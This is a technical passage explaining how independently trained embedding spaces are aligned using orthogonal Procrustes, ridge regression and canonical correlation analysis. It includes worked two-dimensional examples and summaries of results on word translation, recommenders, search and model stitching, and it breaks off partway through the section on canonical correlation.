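# Aligning independently trained embedding spaces with Procrustes, canonical correlation and shared anchors

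## Why separately trained embedding spaces do not match

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model produces for an item such as a word, an image or a document. A model's vectors form its embedding space, and training arranges that space so that similar items lie close together. Search engines and recommender systems rely on this to find related items by looking for nearby vectors. A second model trained separately on the same data will usually give the same items quite different coordinates, so the distance between a vector from one model and a vector from the other does not indicate how similar the items are. Embedding alignment connects two such spaces, usually with the help of some items whose vectors are available in both.

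*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) illustrates the mismatch with a picture of a Persian cat. One network encodes it as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and another as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. Both networks may classify cats equally well, even though the two lists have no apparent relation to each other.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a loss function, a numerical measure of error, as small as possible. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, point out that the losses behind most embedding models depend only on distances or dot products between embeddings. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Cosine similarity is the dot product after both vectors have been scaled to length one.) Now rotate the whole space.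 In symbols, multiply every vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity. Then

(Qx)·(Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x·y

for every pair of items, so the loss stays exactly the same. The same goes for a mirror image. The data can settle the shape of the cloud of points, but no amount of data will settle which way round it lies.

The following two-dimensional example uses four anchors, which are items with embeddings in both spaces, and one test item.

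| Item | Space A | Space B | Space C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Anchor 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Anchor 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Test item | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) |

Space B is A turned by 90 degrees anticlockwise. Space C is B with its first coordinate tripled. The dot products of the test item with the four anchors are 4, 1, −4 and −1 in both A and B, so a loss computed only from dot products would have the same value in both spaces. Yet the test item's vectors in A and B are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0, so someone who compared them directly would conclude that they were unrelated.

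Real training runs behave much like A and B. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) several times on images of handwritten digits, changing only the random elements of training. Plots of the two-dimensional embeddings were nearly rotated or mirrored copies of one picture. Maiorca repeated this with larger embeddings and five runs, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to draw each space in two dimensions. Fitting the analysis to each space separately gave five very similar pictures, but fitting it to one space and applying it to the other four gave a jumble.

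Word embeddings show the same mismatch. Moschella and colleagues compared the vectors of about 20,000 English words shared by two older models, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01.

The invariance of the loss partly explains why the spaces differ by a rotation rather than some other distortion. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), by Simon Kornblith and colleagues, adds an argument about the training process. Networks usually start from random weights whose distribution has no preferred direction, so rotating the activations inside a network by a fixed amount does not change the distribution of paths that training follows. An arbitrary linear transformation, one that stretches some directions more than others, would change that distribution. The rotation is therefore random, while the architecture, the data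 and the loss influence the stretching. This argument covers two runs of the same training recipe and does not establish anything about models trained with different recipes.

### Anchors and frozen encoders

One way to avoid the problem is to train both models together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned a single space for images and text by training on 400 million image–text pairs to place each image near its own caption. Joint training on that scale is not possible where pairs are scarce, as in medicine. Maystre and colleagues also note that, even with joint training, images and texts still cluster in separate regions in CLIP and similar models, a pattern called the modality gap.

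Alignment after training uses two finished models as frozen encoders, meaning that they produce embeddings but their weights no longer change. The only addition is a simple connection between the two spaces, computed from anchors. An anchor can be one item that both encoders can process, such as a sentence passed through two text models, or a matching pair, such as a photograph and its caption or a review in two languages.

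Anchors work because each known match rules out some of the maps between the spaces that training left possible. In the example, knowing only that (2, 0) in A corresponds to (0, 2) in B leaves two candidates, the 90-degree turn and the mirror image that swaps the two coordinates. Anchor 2 rules out the mirror image, which would send (0, 1) to (1, 0) instead of to its actual partner, (−1, 0).

Embedding spaces often need aligning for routine reasons. A company retrains its recommender on recent ratings, and a system built on last month's vectors cannot use the new ones. A search company wants a better model for queries but cannot recompute its document embeddings, perhaps because it no longer has the original texts. Maystre and colleagues study both cases.

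### Two uses and two measures

Most uses of an aligned pair of spaces come down to stitching or retrieval.

Stitching means joining the encoder of one model to a classifier or decoder trained on another model's embeddings. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* with six pretrained image encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Classifiers reached an average accuracy of 0.95 on the embeddings they were trained on. Their accuracy fell to 0.16 on another encoder's embeddings without alignment, close to the 0.10 expected from random guessing, and recovered to 0.93 with an orthogonal map fitted on anchors. The team had first standardized every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance, so the rotation alone did not produce the recovery. Still, most of the mismatch between those encoders was a difference of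 coordinates that a simple map could undo.

Retrieval means using an item from one space as a query and ranking the items in the other by closeness, for example using a sentence to find a photograph. The usual measure is Recall@1, the share of queries whose true match ranks first. With images and text, the search can run in either direction, and researchers often average the scores from both directions, as *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) does.

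Recall@1 counts a near miss as a failure, and a high score gets harder to reach as the pool of candidates grows. FOSCTTM, short for "fraction of samples closer than the true match", gives partial credit for near misses. It is the fraction of wrong candidates that lie closer to the query than the true match does, averaged over all queries. A score of 0 is perfect, and random matching gives about 0.5. The measure is used in single-cell biology, where the two spaces hold different molecular measurements of the same cells. *Flow-Guided Target-Space Alignment via Path Consistency* (2026), for instance, reports it alongside Recall@1. *Propensity Score Alignment of Unpaired Multimodal Data* (2024) uses a version that covers matching in both directions between the spaces.

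In the example, suppose we search B for each item of A by plain distance, without aligning the spaces. The nearest vector in B to the test item (2, 1) is (1, 0), the partner of anchor 4. Two of the four wrong candidates are closer than the true match and a third ties with it, so FOSCTTM for this query is 2/4, or 0.5. The nearest vector is also wrong for the other four queries, so Recall@1 is 0. Rotating A by 90 degrees raises Recall@1 to 1 and lowers FOSCTTM to 0.

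An alignment can have both a low FOSCTTM and a low Recall@1. In a pool of 1,000 captions, a FOSCTTM of 0.01 means that about ten wrong captions rank ahead of the right one on average, so Recall@1 could still be close to zero. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, count an alignment of an image encoder with a text encoder as failed when FOSCTTM exceeds 0.05. That is a sensible cut-off for whether two spaces line up at all, but it is little help in judging whether a search tool built on them would work well.

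### The ways in which two spaces can differ

Two embedding spaces that differ only by a 90-degree rotation are easy to align. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the groups of transformations under which researchers treat two sets of embeddings as equivalent, and what each group preserves. Adding two harder cases to these groups gives a list ordered from easiest to hardest.

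| Difference between the spaces | What survives it |
| --- | --- |
| Rotation or reflection | Distances, angles and dot products |
| Uniform scaling (every coordinate times the same number) | Angles, and the order of distances |
| Shift (the same vector added to every item) | Distances, but not cosine similarity |
| Unequal stretching (a different factor for each coordinate) | Straight lines, but neither distances nor angles |
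| General invertible linear map | Straight lines, but neither distances nor angles |
| Nonlinear change | Perhaps only which items are neighbours |
| Different information | Only what both models encode |

An isometry is a transformation that preserves all distances, such as a rotation with or without a shift. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, describe the isometries as a subgroup of the similarities, which also allow uniform scaling. The similarities are in turn a subgroup of the affine maps, which allow any invertible linear map plus a shift.

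Some differences between the spaces are easy to remove. Subtracting each space's mean (centring) removes a shift, and dividing all the vectors in a space by the same length removes uniform scaling. A difference in the number of coordinates need not matter much either, since padding the shorter vectors with zeros preserves their geometry.

Unequal stretching can change which items are nearest neighbours, as space C shows. In A, the test item is at distance 1 from anchor 1 and distance 2 from anchor 2. In C, it is at distance 3 from anchor 1 and distance 2 from anchor 2, so anchor 2 is now the nearest. No combination of rotation, uniform scaling and shift can therefore turn A into C, but the linear rule that sends (x, y) to (−3y, x) does so exactly.

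Each alignment method can handle some of these differences but not others. An orthogonal Procrustes map is the rotation or reflection that brings the anchors of one space closest to their partners in the other. Once the data are centred and scaled, which removes shifts and uniform scaling, it corrects rotations and reflections but not unequal stretching. Relative representations describe each item by its similarities to the anchors. With cosine similarity, they do not change under rotation or uniform scaling, but they do change under stretching, and under a shift unless the spaces are centred. An unconstrained linear map, such as one fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), can undo stretching. So can canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each space, along which matching items correlate most strongly. These correlations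 do not change under an invertible linear map, a fact that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*. None of these methods fully corrects a nonlinear change. Nor can any map supply information that one encoder never received, such as the colour of a dog when the caption does not mention it.

A more tolerant alignment method can fit spaces that are unrelated. Klabunde and colleagues describe a related dispute among researchers who measure the similarity of networks. One side argues that any invertible linear difference is harmless, because the next linear layer of a network could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues object that with more dimensions than items, every pair of full-rank sets of embeddings then counts as equivalent. The same objection applies to alignment. In two dimensions, a linear map can send any two independent anchors exactly onto any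 two targets, including the wrong ones, so a perfect fit on those anchors is no evidence that the spaces are related. A rotation cannot do this in general, so a good fit with a rotation is evidence that they are.

The best alignment method also depends on the intended use. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) compares methods that connect several spaces at once and reports that maps that reshape each space to maximize agreement between matching items suit retrieval, because they can suppress whatever is peculiar to one model. This reshaping also distorts each model's internal geometry, which harms stitching, so rigid maps, which preserve that geometry, work better for that purpose.

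### Why one might expect alignment to work at all

The argument about rotations does not guarantee that two models with different architectures, or an image model and a text model, will learn embedding spaces with similar shapes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known reason to expect that they will. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, and more so as they grow larger and more capable. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same event, so good encoders of either should arrange events in the same way.

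Huh and colleagues measured convergence by how many nearest neighbours two models share, and acknowledged that the score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They also noted that models cannot converge where their inputs carry different information. For example, a photograph cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks even when the embeddings have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of items many times to measure the score produced by chance, and counted only the excess. Most of the convergence in measures of overall shape then disappeared. The agreement between images and text on which items are neighbours survived, but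 the agreement on how far apart those neighbours are did not. If that is right, a single rotation between an image space and a text space should bring matching items into roughly the right neighbourhood, but often no closer. Two text encoders, or two versions of one recommender, are much more likely to fit closely. For such cases, Maystre and colleagues proved that if two models approximately agree on the dot products between items, some rotation or reflection brings their spaces close together.

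## Linear maps and orthogonal Procrustes

Much of what researchers know about finding a map between two embedding spaces comes from word translation. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained word vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text. They plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five in English and Spanish, then did the same for a few animals. After they rotated the plots by hand, the words formed similar patterns in both languages. They guessed that a single matrix could map one language's space onto the other's, and that a small dictionary would be enough to learn it.

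Their anchors were the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language, paired with translations from Google Translate. They fitted a matrix W that minimized the total squared distance between each mapped vector Wx and the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and took the nearest word in the other language by cosine similarity. On the next 1,000 words, Recall@1 from English to Spanish was 33%, compared with 13% for matching words by spelling. From English to Czech, the figures were 27% and 5%. Training the vectors on billions of words raised English–Spanish Recall@1 to 53%. All of these figures are underestimates because correct synonyms counted as errors.

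Translations were also more reliable when the match was closer. When Mikolov and colleagues translated only the words whose mapped vector had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or more with some Spanish word, they covered 54% of the test words, and Recall@1 on those rose to 71%.

### From a free map to a rotation

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, pointed out that this recipe mixes three measures of closeness: dot products for training the word vectors, squared distances for fitting the map, and cosine similarity for the final lookup. They scaled every word vector to length one during training, which makes the dot product and the cosine the same. They then required the map to keep vectors at length one, which means that a square matrix must be orthogonal. They compared Recall@1 for the two recipes on 6,000 English–Spanish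 pairs, using nine tenths as anchors and one tenth for testing in each of ten rounds.

| Dimensions (English, Spanish) | Original vectors, free linear map | Unit-length vectors, orthogonal map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300, 300 | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| 500, 500 | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| 700, 700 | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 800, 200 | 35.4% | 40.1% |

When both spaces had the same dimension, the free map got worse as that dimension increased, while the orthogonal map improved slightly. The free map's decline looks like overfitting, because each added dimension gives it more weights to fit from the same 5,400 anchors. But the two recipes also use different vectors, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from orthogonality.

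Xing and colleagues found their matrix by an approximate procedure of small steps and corrections. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2016), in *Learning Principled Bilingual Mappings of Word Embeddings While Preserving Monolingual Invariance*, gave an efficient exact method. It produced the best translations of its time without any loss on a test of analogies within one language. In such a test, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should land near "queen". An orthogonal map cannot damage these relations because it does not distort the space. However, the method assumes that the two spaces are already close to isometric, and *Meemi, a Simple Method for Postprocessing and Integrating Crosslingual Word Embeddings* cites several studies arguing that this is not true of some language pairs.

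Researchers still use the method to compare language models. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tests whether a small model trained only on French is structured like GPT-2, an English model. An orthogonal map fitted on 194 French–English word pairs reached a Recall@1 of 69% on held-out pairs. The same test against a model that had failed to learn English grammar gave 25%. There were only 48 held-out pairs, and chance was about a tenth of the score, so the candidate pool must have been small and the 69% is not comparable with the figures from 2013. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that monolingual models of different languages grow steadily more similar as their training text increases from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, which fits the gain that Mikolov and colleagues got from larger corpora.

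### Preparing the vectors

Centring and rescaling come before the fit. Centring subtracts the mean of a space's anchors, and the same mean must be subtracted from every later item. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared 30 sets of embeddings from text, image and multimodal models on the same captioned photographs. They found that centring the embeddings and rescaling them to length one made every pair of models agree better on which items are neighbours.

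Centring alone does not align two spaces. Maystre and colleagues give an example with the vectors (1, −ε) and (1, ε) in one space and (−ε, 1) and (ε, 1) in the other, where ε is a small number. Swapping the two coordinates aligns them perfectly. Centring leaves (0, −ε) and (0, ε) in the first space and (−ε, 0) and (ε, 0) in the second, so every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other.

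Scaling vectors to length one suits retrieval by cosine similarity, but it discards any information in their lengths. In word embeddings, for example, length is related to how often a word occurs.

An orthogonal matrix is square, so the two spaces need the same number of dimensions. The usual fix is to pad the shorter vectors with zeros. Another option is to reduce the larger space to its leading principal components, which discards the directions in which it varies least. A third is to fit a rectangular matrix with orthonormal rows, which rotates the larger space and drops the extra dimensions in one step.

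### Least squares and ridge regression

Write the anchors of the first space as the columns of a matrix X and their partners as the columns of Y, both with D rows. The free linear map minimizes the total squared error ‖WX − Y‖², and setting the derivative to zero gives

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

The first factor, YXᵀ, is the cross-covariance of the centred anchors multiplied by their number. The second, (XXᵀ)⁻¹, corrects for how the anchors vary within the first space. For the four anchors of spaces A and C, which are already centred, YXᵀ has rows (0, −6) and (8, 0), and XXᵀ is diagonal with entries 8 and 2. So W has rows (0, −3) and (1, 0), and it maps the test item (2, 1) to (−3, 2), its exact position in C.

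The inverse exists only if the anchors span all D dimensions, which takes at least D of them. Even then, directions in which the anchors barely vary get unreliable weights, because the inverse divides by a small number. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the error, and the solution becomes

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

With λ = 2 in the example, the rows of W become (0, −1.5) and (0.8, 0), and the test item lands at (−1.5, 1.6). The penalty halves the weight on A's second coordinate but cuts the weight on the first by only a fifth, because the anchors have four times the variance along the first. This shrinkage makes the map less accurate here because the data contain no noise. With noisy anchors, it mostly removes what the anchors could not have determined. An affine map adds a constant shift to W, but a least-squares fit doesn't need the shift if both spaces are centred.

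### The orthogonal solution

Peter Schönemann solved the orthogonal version in 1966, for use in psychology. The problem is to minimize ‖QX − Y‖² over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I. The solution takes three steps.

1. Compute the cross-covariance M = YXᵀ.
2. Take its singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values.
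3. Set Q = UVᵀ.

Each singular value measures how strongly the anchors vary together along a pair of directions, a column of V in the first space and the corresponding column of U in the second. The matrix Q maps each column of V to the corresponding column of U, regardless of the singular value.

To see why this is the best choice, expand the error. Since Q preserves lengths,

‖QX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀM),

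where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make tr(QᵀM) as large as possible. Substituting the decomposition turns it into tr(ZΣ), where Z = VᵀQᵀU is itself orthogonal. This is the sum of the singular values, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of Z, and no entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ.

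For spaces A and B, M has the rows (0, −2) and (8, 0). Its singular values are 8 and 2, V is the identity, and U has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). So Q sends (x, y) to (−y, x), the 90-degree turn that created B, and the test item lands exactly on (−1, 2). (Software that stores items as rows instead of columns uses the transpose, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).)

For spaces A and C, M has the rows (0, −6) and (8, 0). The singular values are now 8 and 6, but U, V and Q are the same as before. The threefold stretch affects only Σ, which the third step discards. The test item again maps to (−1, 2), but its true position in C is (−3, 2), and the vector in C nearest to the mapped point is the partner of anchor 1. Adding a uniform scale factor would hardly help, since the best one, 1.4, puts the test item at (−1.4, 2.8). The problem is partly visible in the anchors, because anchors 2 and 4 each miss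 their partners by a distance of 2.

Standardizing each coordinate to unit variance before the fit fixes this case. The anchors of A and C then all lie on the axes at distance √2 from the origin, so a rotation matches them exactly. Undoing C's scaling afterward puts the test item at (−3, 2). This works because C's stretch runs along the coordinate axes, but standardizing would not remove a stretch along a diagonal. If researchers standardized the coordinates first, a map they report as "orthogonal" can therefore include per-coordinate scaling as well as a rotation.

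### How close a rotation can come

The procedure always returns the best rotation or reflection, even when the best one is useless. Maystre and colleagues proved a limit on its error. Take every pair of items, compute their dot product in each of the two spaces, and let δ be the root-mean-square difference between the two. After the Procrustes map, the mean squared distance between an item's mapped vector and its partner is at most

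√(2D) · δ.

The proof starts from the matrix of all dot products within a space, which determines the embeddings up to a rotation. This matrix has a unique positive square root, and a known inequality bounds the difference between two such square roots by the difference between the original matrices. The factor √(2D) appears because each square root has rank at most D, so their difference has rank at most 2D.

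After alignment, the mean squared distance between matching vectors is at most √(2D) times the typical difference between the two models' cosine similarities. With D = 768, a common size, √(2D) is about 39, so if the similarities typically differ by 0.01, the mean squared distance is at most 0.39. The squared distance between unit vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so matching vectors then have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80. If the similarities differ by 0.05, the limit is about 1.96, which guarantees almost nothing, because vectors at right angles have a squared distance of 2. In eight dimensions √(2D) is only 4, and the same difference of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.2.

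No better limit of this form is possible, because Maystre and colleagues constructed a case that reaches it. In that case, items come in pairs that share a point in one space and sit at opposite points in the other. Across 21 pairs of text encoders, however, the distance after alignment stayed well below the limit, so a rotation may still work well when δ is large. A small δ is a good reason to expect success. The theorem covers the items used in the fit, and it extends to new items only if the anchors resemble them.

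### Recommenders, search engines and mixed media

Maystre and colleagues then tested the Procrustes map in three settings. The first was a movie recommender that might be retrained monthly. They trained it four times on six-month windows of MovieLens, a public collection of movie ratings, moving the window forward a month each time. Each window held about 600,000 ratings, and the embeddings had eight dimensions. For each of the 5,000 most-rated movies, they listed the 100 most similar movies according to the new version. They tried to recover that list by comparing the movie's new vector, after alignment, with the other movies' vectors from the first version.

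Without alignment this failed. The Procrustes map recovered more of the lists than any other method, including three that changed the training itself to keep the versions compatible. It also beat the free linear map, even though the free map always fits the anchors at least as well, because an orthogonal map preserves the dot products that define the correct lists. If y is the old vector of some movie and x its new one, Procrustes makes y close to Qx. The score between another movie's mapped vector Qx′ and y is then close to (Qx′)·(Qx), which equals x′·x. A free map W gives a score close to (Wx′)·(Wx) = x′ᵀWᵀWx, and WᵀW stretches some directions relative to others, which changes the order of the movies.

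The methods ranked differently at predicting a movie's genres. Maystre and colleagues trained classifiers for 19 genres on the first version's embeddings and applied them to later versions. The orthogonal map again beat the free one, but the three methods that changed the training beat both. They also beat classifiers retrained on the new embeddings, so keeping a model close to its predecessor seems to have improved the embeddings. The test was fairly easy, since even the first and last windows shared three months of ratings.

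In the second setting, one text encoder had already embedded the documents and another embedded the queries. Maystre and colleagues tried all 49 combinations of seven encoders on three search tasks, each with between 160,000 and 230,000 documents. They fitted each map on 10,000 randomly sampled documents, and performance stopped improving at about that number. Search across different encoders failed almost completely without alignment and became usable with it. On two of the three tasks, replacing a weak query encoder with a stronger one improved the results, sometimes by a large margin, without re-embedding the documents. The orthogonal map consistently beat the free one in these upgrades, but the free map sometimes won when the new query encoder was the weaker of the two. This may be because a rotation preserves the query encoder's geometry, which is less worth preserving when the encoder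 is weak.

The third setting was search over collections that mix images, texts and image–text pairs, using four models of the CLIP type. Because of the modality gap, text queries in these models tend to favour text documents regardless of content. The best earlier remedy was to centre and rescale each kind of embedding. Across four collections, an orthogonal map from one kind of embedding to the other beat the unprocessed embeddings, and the map followed by centring gave the best results overall, ahead of centring alone. Alignment is easier here than between an image model and an unrelated text model, because joint training had already largely aligned the two kinds of embedding.

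### Swapping parts between models

The difference between free and orthogonal maps is less clear when the aim is to reuse a classifier. Maiorca and colleagues fitted four kinds of map between the embeddings of pretrained encoders, after standardizing every coordinate. They fitted an affine map by gradient descent and a linear map by least squares. They then replaced all the singular values of the least-squares solution with 1, which gives the nearest orthogonal matrix. The fourth was the Procrustes map. The table gives the average accuracy of classifiers on the translated embeddings. The first row is for classifying photographs into 100 classes, and the others are for text tasks.

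| Task | Classifier's own encoder | No map | Affine | Linear | Linear, made orthogonal | Procrustes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

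Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal map, because the narrowest class of maps did about as well as the widest. The image results support this. But on the question task, making the least-squares solution orthogonal lowered its accuracy from 0.74 to 0.57, so that solution was not close to orthogonal.

The linear map probably did poorly more because of the anchors than because of the spaces. An affine map is a linear map plus a shift, and standardizing had already removed the shift, so the affine map's extra flexibility cannot explain why it did better. But Maiorca and colleagues used roughly as many anchors as there were dimensions, and least squares then fits the noise in the anchors almost perfectly. Stopping gradient descent early limits this overfitting, much as a ridge penalty does. Scaling the vectors to length one instead of standardizing them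 hurt the linear map most, lowering its accuracy on the question task to 0.44.

An affine map aligned the embeddings of image autoencoders slightly better than Procrustes did. Maiorca and colleagues trained the same autoencoder twice with different random seeds and translated the first one's embeddings for the second one's decoder, using 1,000 anchors in 500 dimensions. On handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target was 0.94 with the affine map and 0.90 with Procrustes. They take this as evidence that two runs can differ by more than a rotation. The decoded images were about equally accurate with either map, with an error of 0.02, compared with 0.14 without a map.

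They also translated text embeddings into image embeddings, using 2,000 anchors from a set of news articles with photographs. A topic classifier trained on the photographs could then classify the articles from their text. Translation worked better from text encoders than from image encoders, and some image classifiers were more accurate on translated text than on photographs. Choosing among news topics is far easier than finding the one photograph that belongs to an article, so these results do not show that text and image spaces match item by item.

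### When a linear map should exist

If a model's loss depends only on distances or dot products between its embeddings, rotating all the embeddings together leaves the loss unchanged. Language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) allow a wider range of changes. They score each candidate token by the dot product of a vector h for the context and a vector w for the token. Multiplying every h by an invertible matrix G, and every w by the inverse transpose of G, leaves all of these scores unchanged. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, conclude that next-token training can fix a context's vector at best up to an invertible linear map. In theory, then, the map between two such models is linear at best and need not be a rotation. Training from random weights may still favour rotations in practice, as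 Kornblith's argument suggests for repeated runs of one recipe.

A 2020 theorem by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues guarantees that embeddings from separate training runs are related by a linear map. It covers many kinds of model, but only when the architecture, objective and data all match. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (2026) offers a looser definition of identifiability that is closer to real training, in which two runs may differ by a simple map plus a small error.

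Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested how well affine maps work between models that share none of these things. Classifiers mostly kept their accuracy on mapped embeddings. A sentiment classifier for film reviews, trained on Google's Gemini embeddings, scored 94.5% on Gemini embeddings and 93.1% on embeddings mapped from OpenAI's model. The largest drop in their main tests was from 97.0% to 91.2%.

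Gorbett and Jana then combined two chat models during text generation. A language model's final layer, its output head, turns a context's vector into scores for the next token. They fitted a ridge map from one model's final context vectors to the other's on 4,000 examples and used the second model's frozen head to choose every token. On 100 multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 70% correctly and Llama 3 8B alone answered 58%. Accuracy was 68% with Qwen's vectors and Llama's head, and 48% with Llama's vectors and Qwen's head. The knowledge was evidently in the vectors, and the head did little more than convert them into token scores.

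Whether a pair worked depended heavily on the tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the quality of the text had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of tokens that the two models split alike. The theory would predict this, because if two models assign similar probabilities to the same list of tokens, their scores must nearly agree, and a linear map between their context vectors follows. This argument doesn't apply when the token lists differ.

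Gorbett and Jana also report that the linear relation appears only in the last one or two layers, since maps between middle layers gave 0% on the exam questions. This result is limited evidence against a linear relation in the middle layers, because the test sent the mapped vectors straight to an output head built for final-layer vectors. The head might well have failed on the second model's own middle-layer vectors too.

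Their claim that the map hardly depends on the data used to fit it also needs qualifying. With maps fitted on unrelated text from Wikipedia and film reviews, the classifiers scored between 54% and 80% on DBpedia, compared with about 99% with their own encoders. Adding 128 DBpedia examples raised the scores to between 94% and 97%. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the fit depends on the input. Both Procrustes and free linear maps between language models fitted best on natural sentences, less well on lists of real words or grammatical sentences of invented words, and worst on lists of invented words. Because a map describes the relation between two models on a certain kind of input, the anchors should resemble the inputs it will be used on.

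Bangachev and colleagues propose that separately trained models should be linearly related because an embedding is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the item, such as "animal" or "outdoors". The attributes are facts about the item, so they are the same for all good models, but the directions and the weight given to each attribute differ. If the directions within each model are nearly at right angles and the weights are similar, two models will have similar dot products, and the theorem of Maystre and colleagues then implies that a rotation approximately aligns them. If one model weights some attributes more heavily than the other does, the spaces differ by a stretch, which an unconstrained linear map can undo if there are no more attributes than dimensions. When the weights also vary from item to item, no linear map fits exactly. To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues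 extracted attributes from 30 sets of embeddings with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Items' neighbours usually matched better across models when computed from these attributes than from the original embeddings, especially when one model handled images and the other text.

Balestriero and LeCun give conditions under which a rotation should be enough to align two embedding spaces, even when one comes from images and the other from text. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give two views of the same thing nearby vectors, while a second term in the loss keeps the vectors from all collapsing to one point. Suppose one such encoder learns from images and another from text, and the two views in each training pair are separate observations of related scenes, such as two photographs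 or two captions. They proved that the two encoders then learn the same embedding up to a rotation if the pairs link the same scenes in both media and the solution is unique apart from rotations. Anchors are then needed only to determine the rotation, which the Procrustes map recovers exactly. The theorem also assumes that each observation fully identifies its scene, which no caption does. When the pairs link different scenes in the two media, a second theorem bounds the remaining error by how much the two sets of links differ.

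In practice the rotation is far from exact. Balestriero and LeCun trained three text encoders on the captions of 29,000 photographs and connected each to DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, through a single map with orthonormal rows fitted on about 1,000 pairs. They then searched for the right caption among 1,000. Recall@1 was 24.6% for the encoder trained on different captions of the same photograph, 13.3% for one trained on fragments of a single caption, and 11.8% for one trained by next-token prediction. Fitting the map on 30,000 pairs raised the best result to 34.6%, so part of the error came from estimating the rotation. An encoder of the same kind trained only on web text reached 46.4%, close to the 48% to 49% of two reference encoders, one of them CLIP's text encoder.

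## Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) transforms both spaces, whereas least squares and Procrustes map one space onto the other and leave the target unchanged. CCA finds the directions along which matching items vary together, and items are then compared only along those directions.

Canonical correlation analysis finds a direction a in the first embedding space and a direction b in the second. Each anchor then has two scores, aᵀx from its vector x in the first space and bᵀy from its partner y in the second, and a and b are chosen so that these scores correlate as strongly as possible over the anchors. This a and b are the first pair of canonical directions, and the correlation they reach is the first canonical correlation. Each later pair also maximizes the correlation, but its scores must be uncorrelated with those of all earlier pairs. The process stops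 when there are as many pairs as the smaller space has dimensions. The statistician Harold Hotelling posed this problem in 1936, although Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the idea back to work by Jordan in 1875.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin compare canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a signal that two noisy data sets have in common, with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the strongest signal in one. Geneticists use CCA on different measurements of the same individuals, and neuroscientists use it to link brain activity to behaviour.

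### From the question to the algorithm

Centre both sets of anchors and write them as before, as the columns of X and Y. With n anchors, the covariance matrices of the two spaces are Cx = XXᵀ/n and Cy = YYᵀ/n, and the cross-covariance is M = YXᵀ/n. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

bᵀMa / √(aᵀCx a · bᵀCy b).

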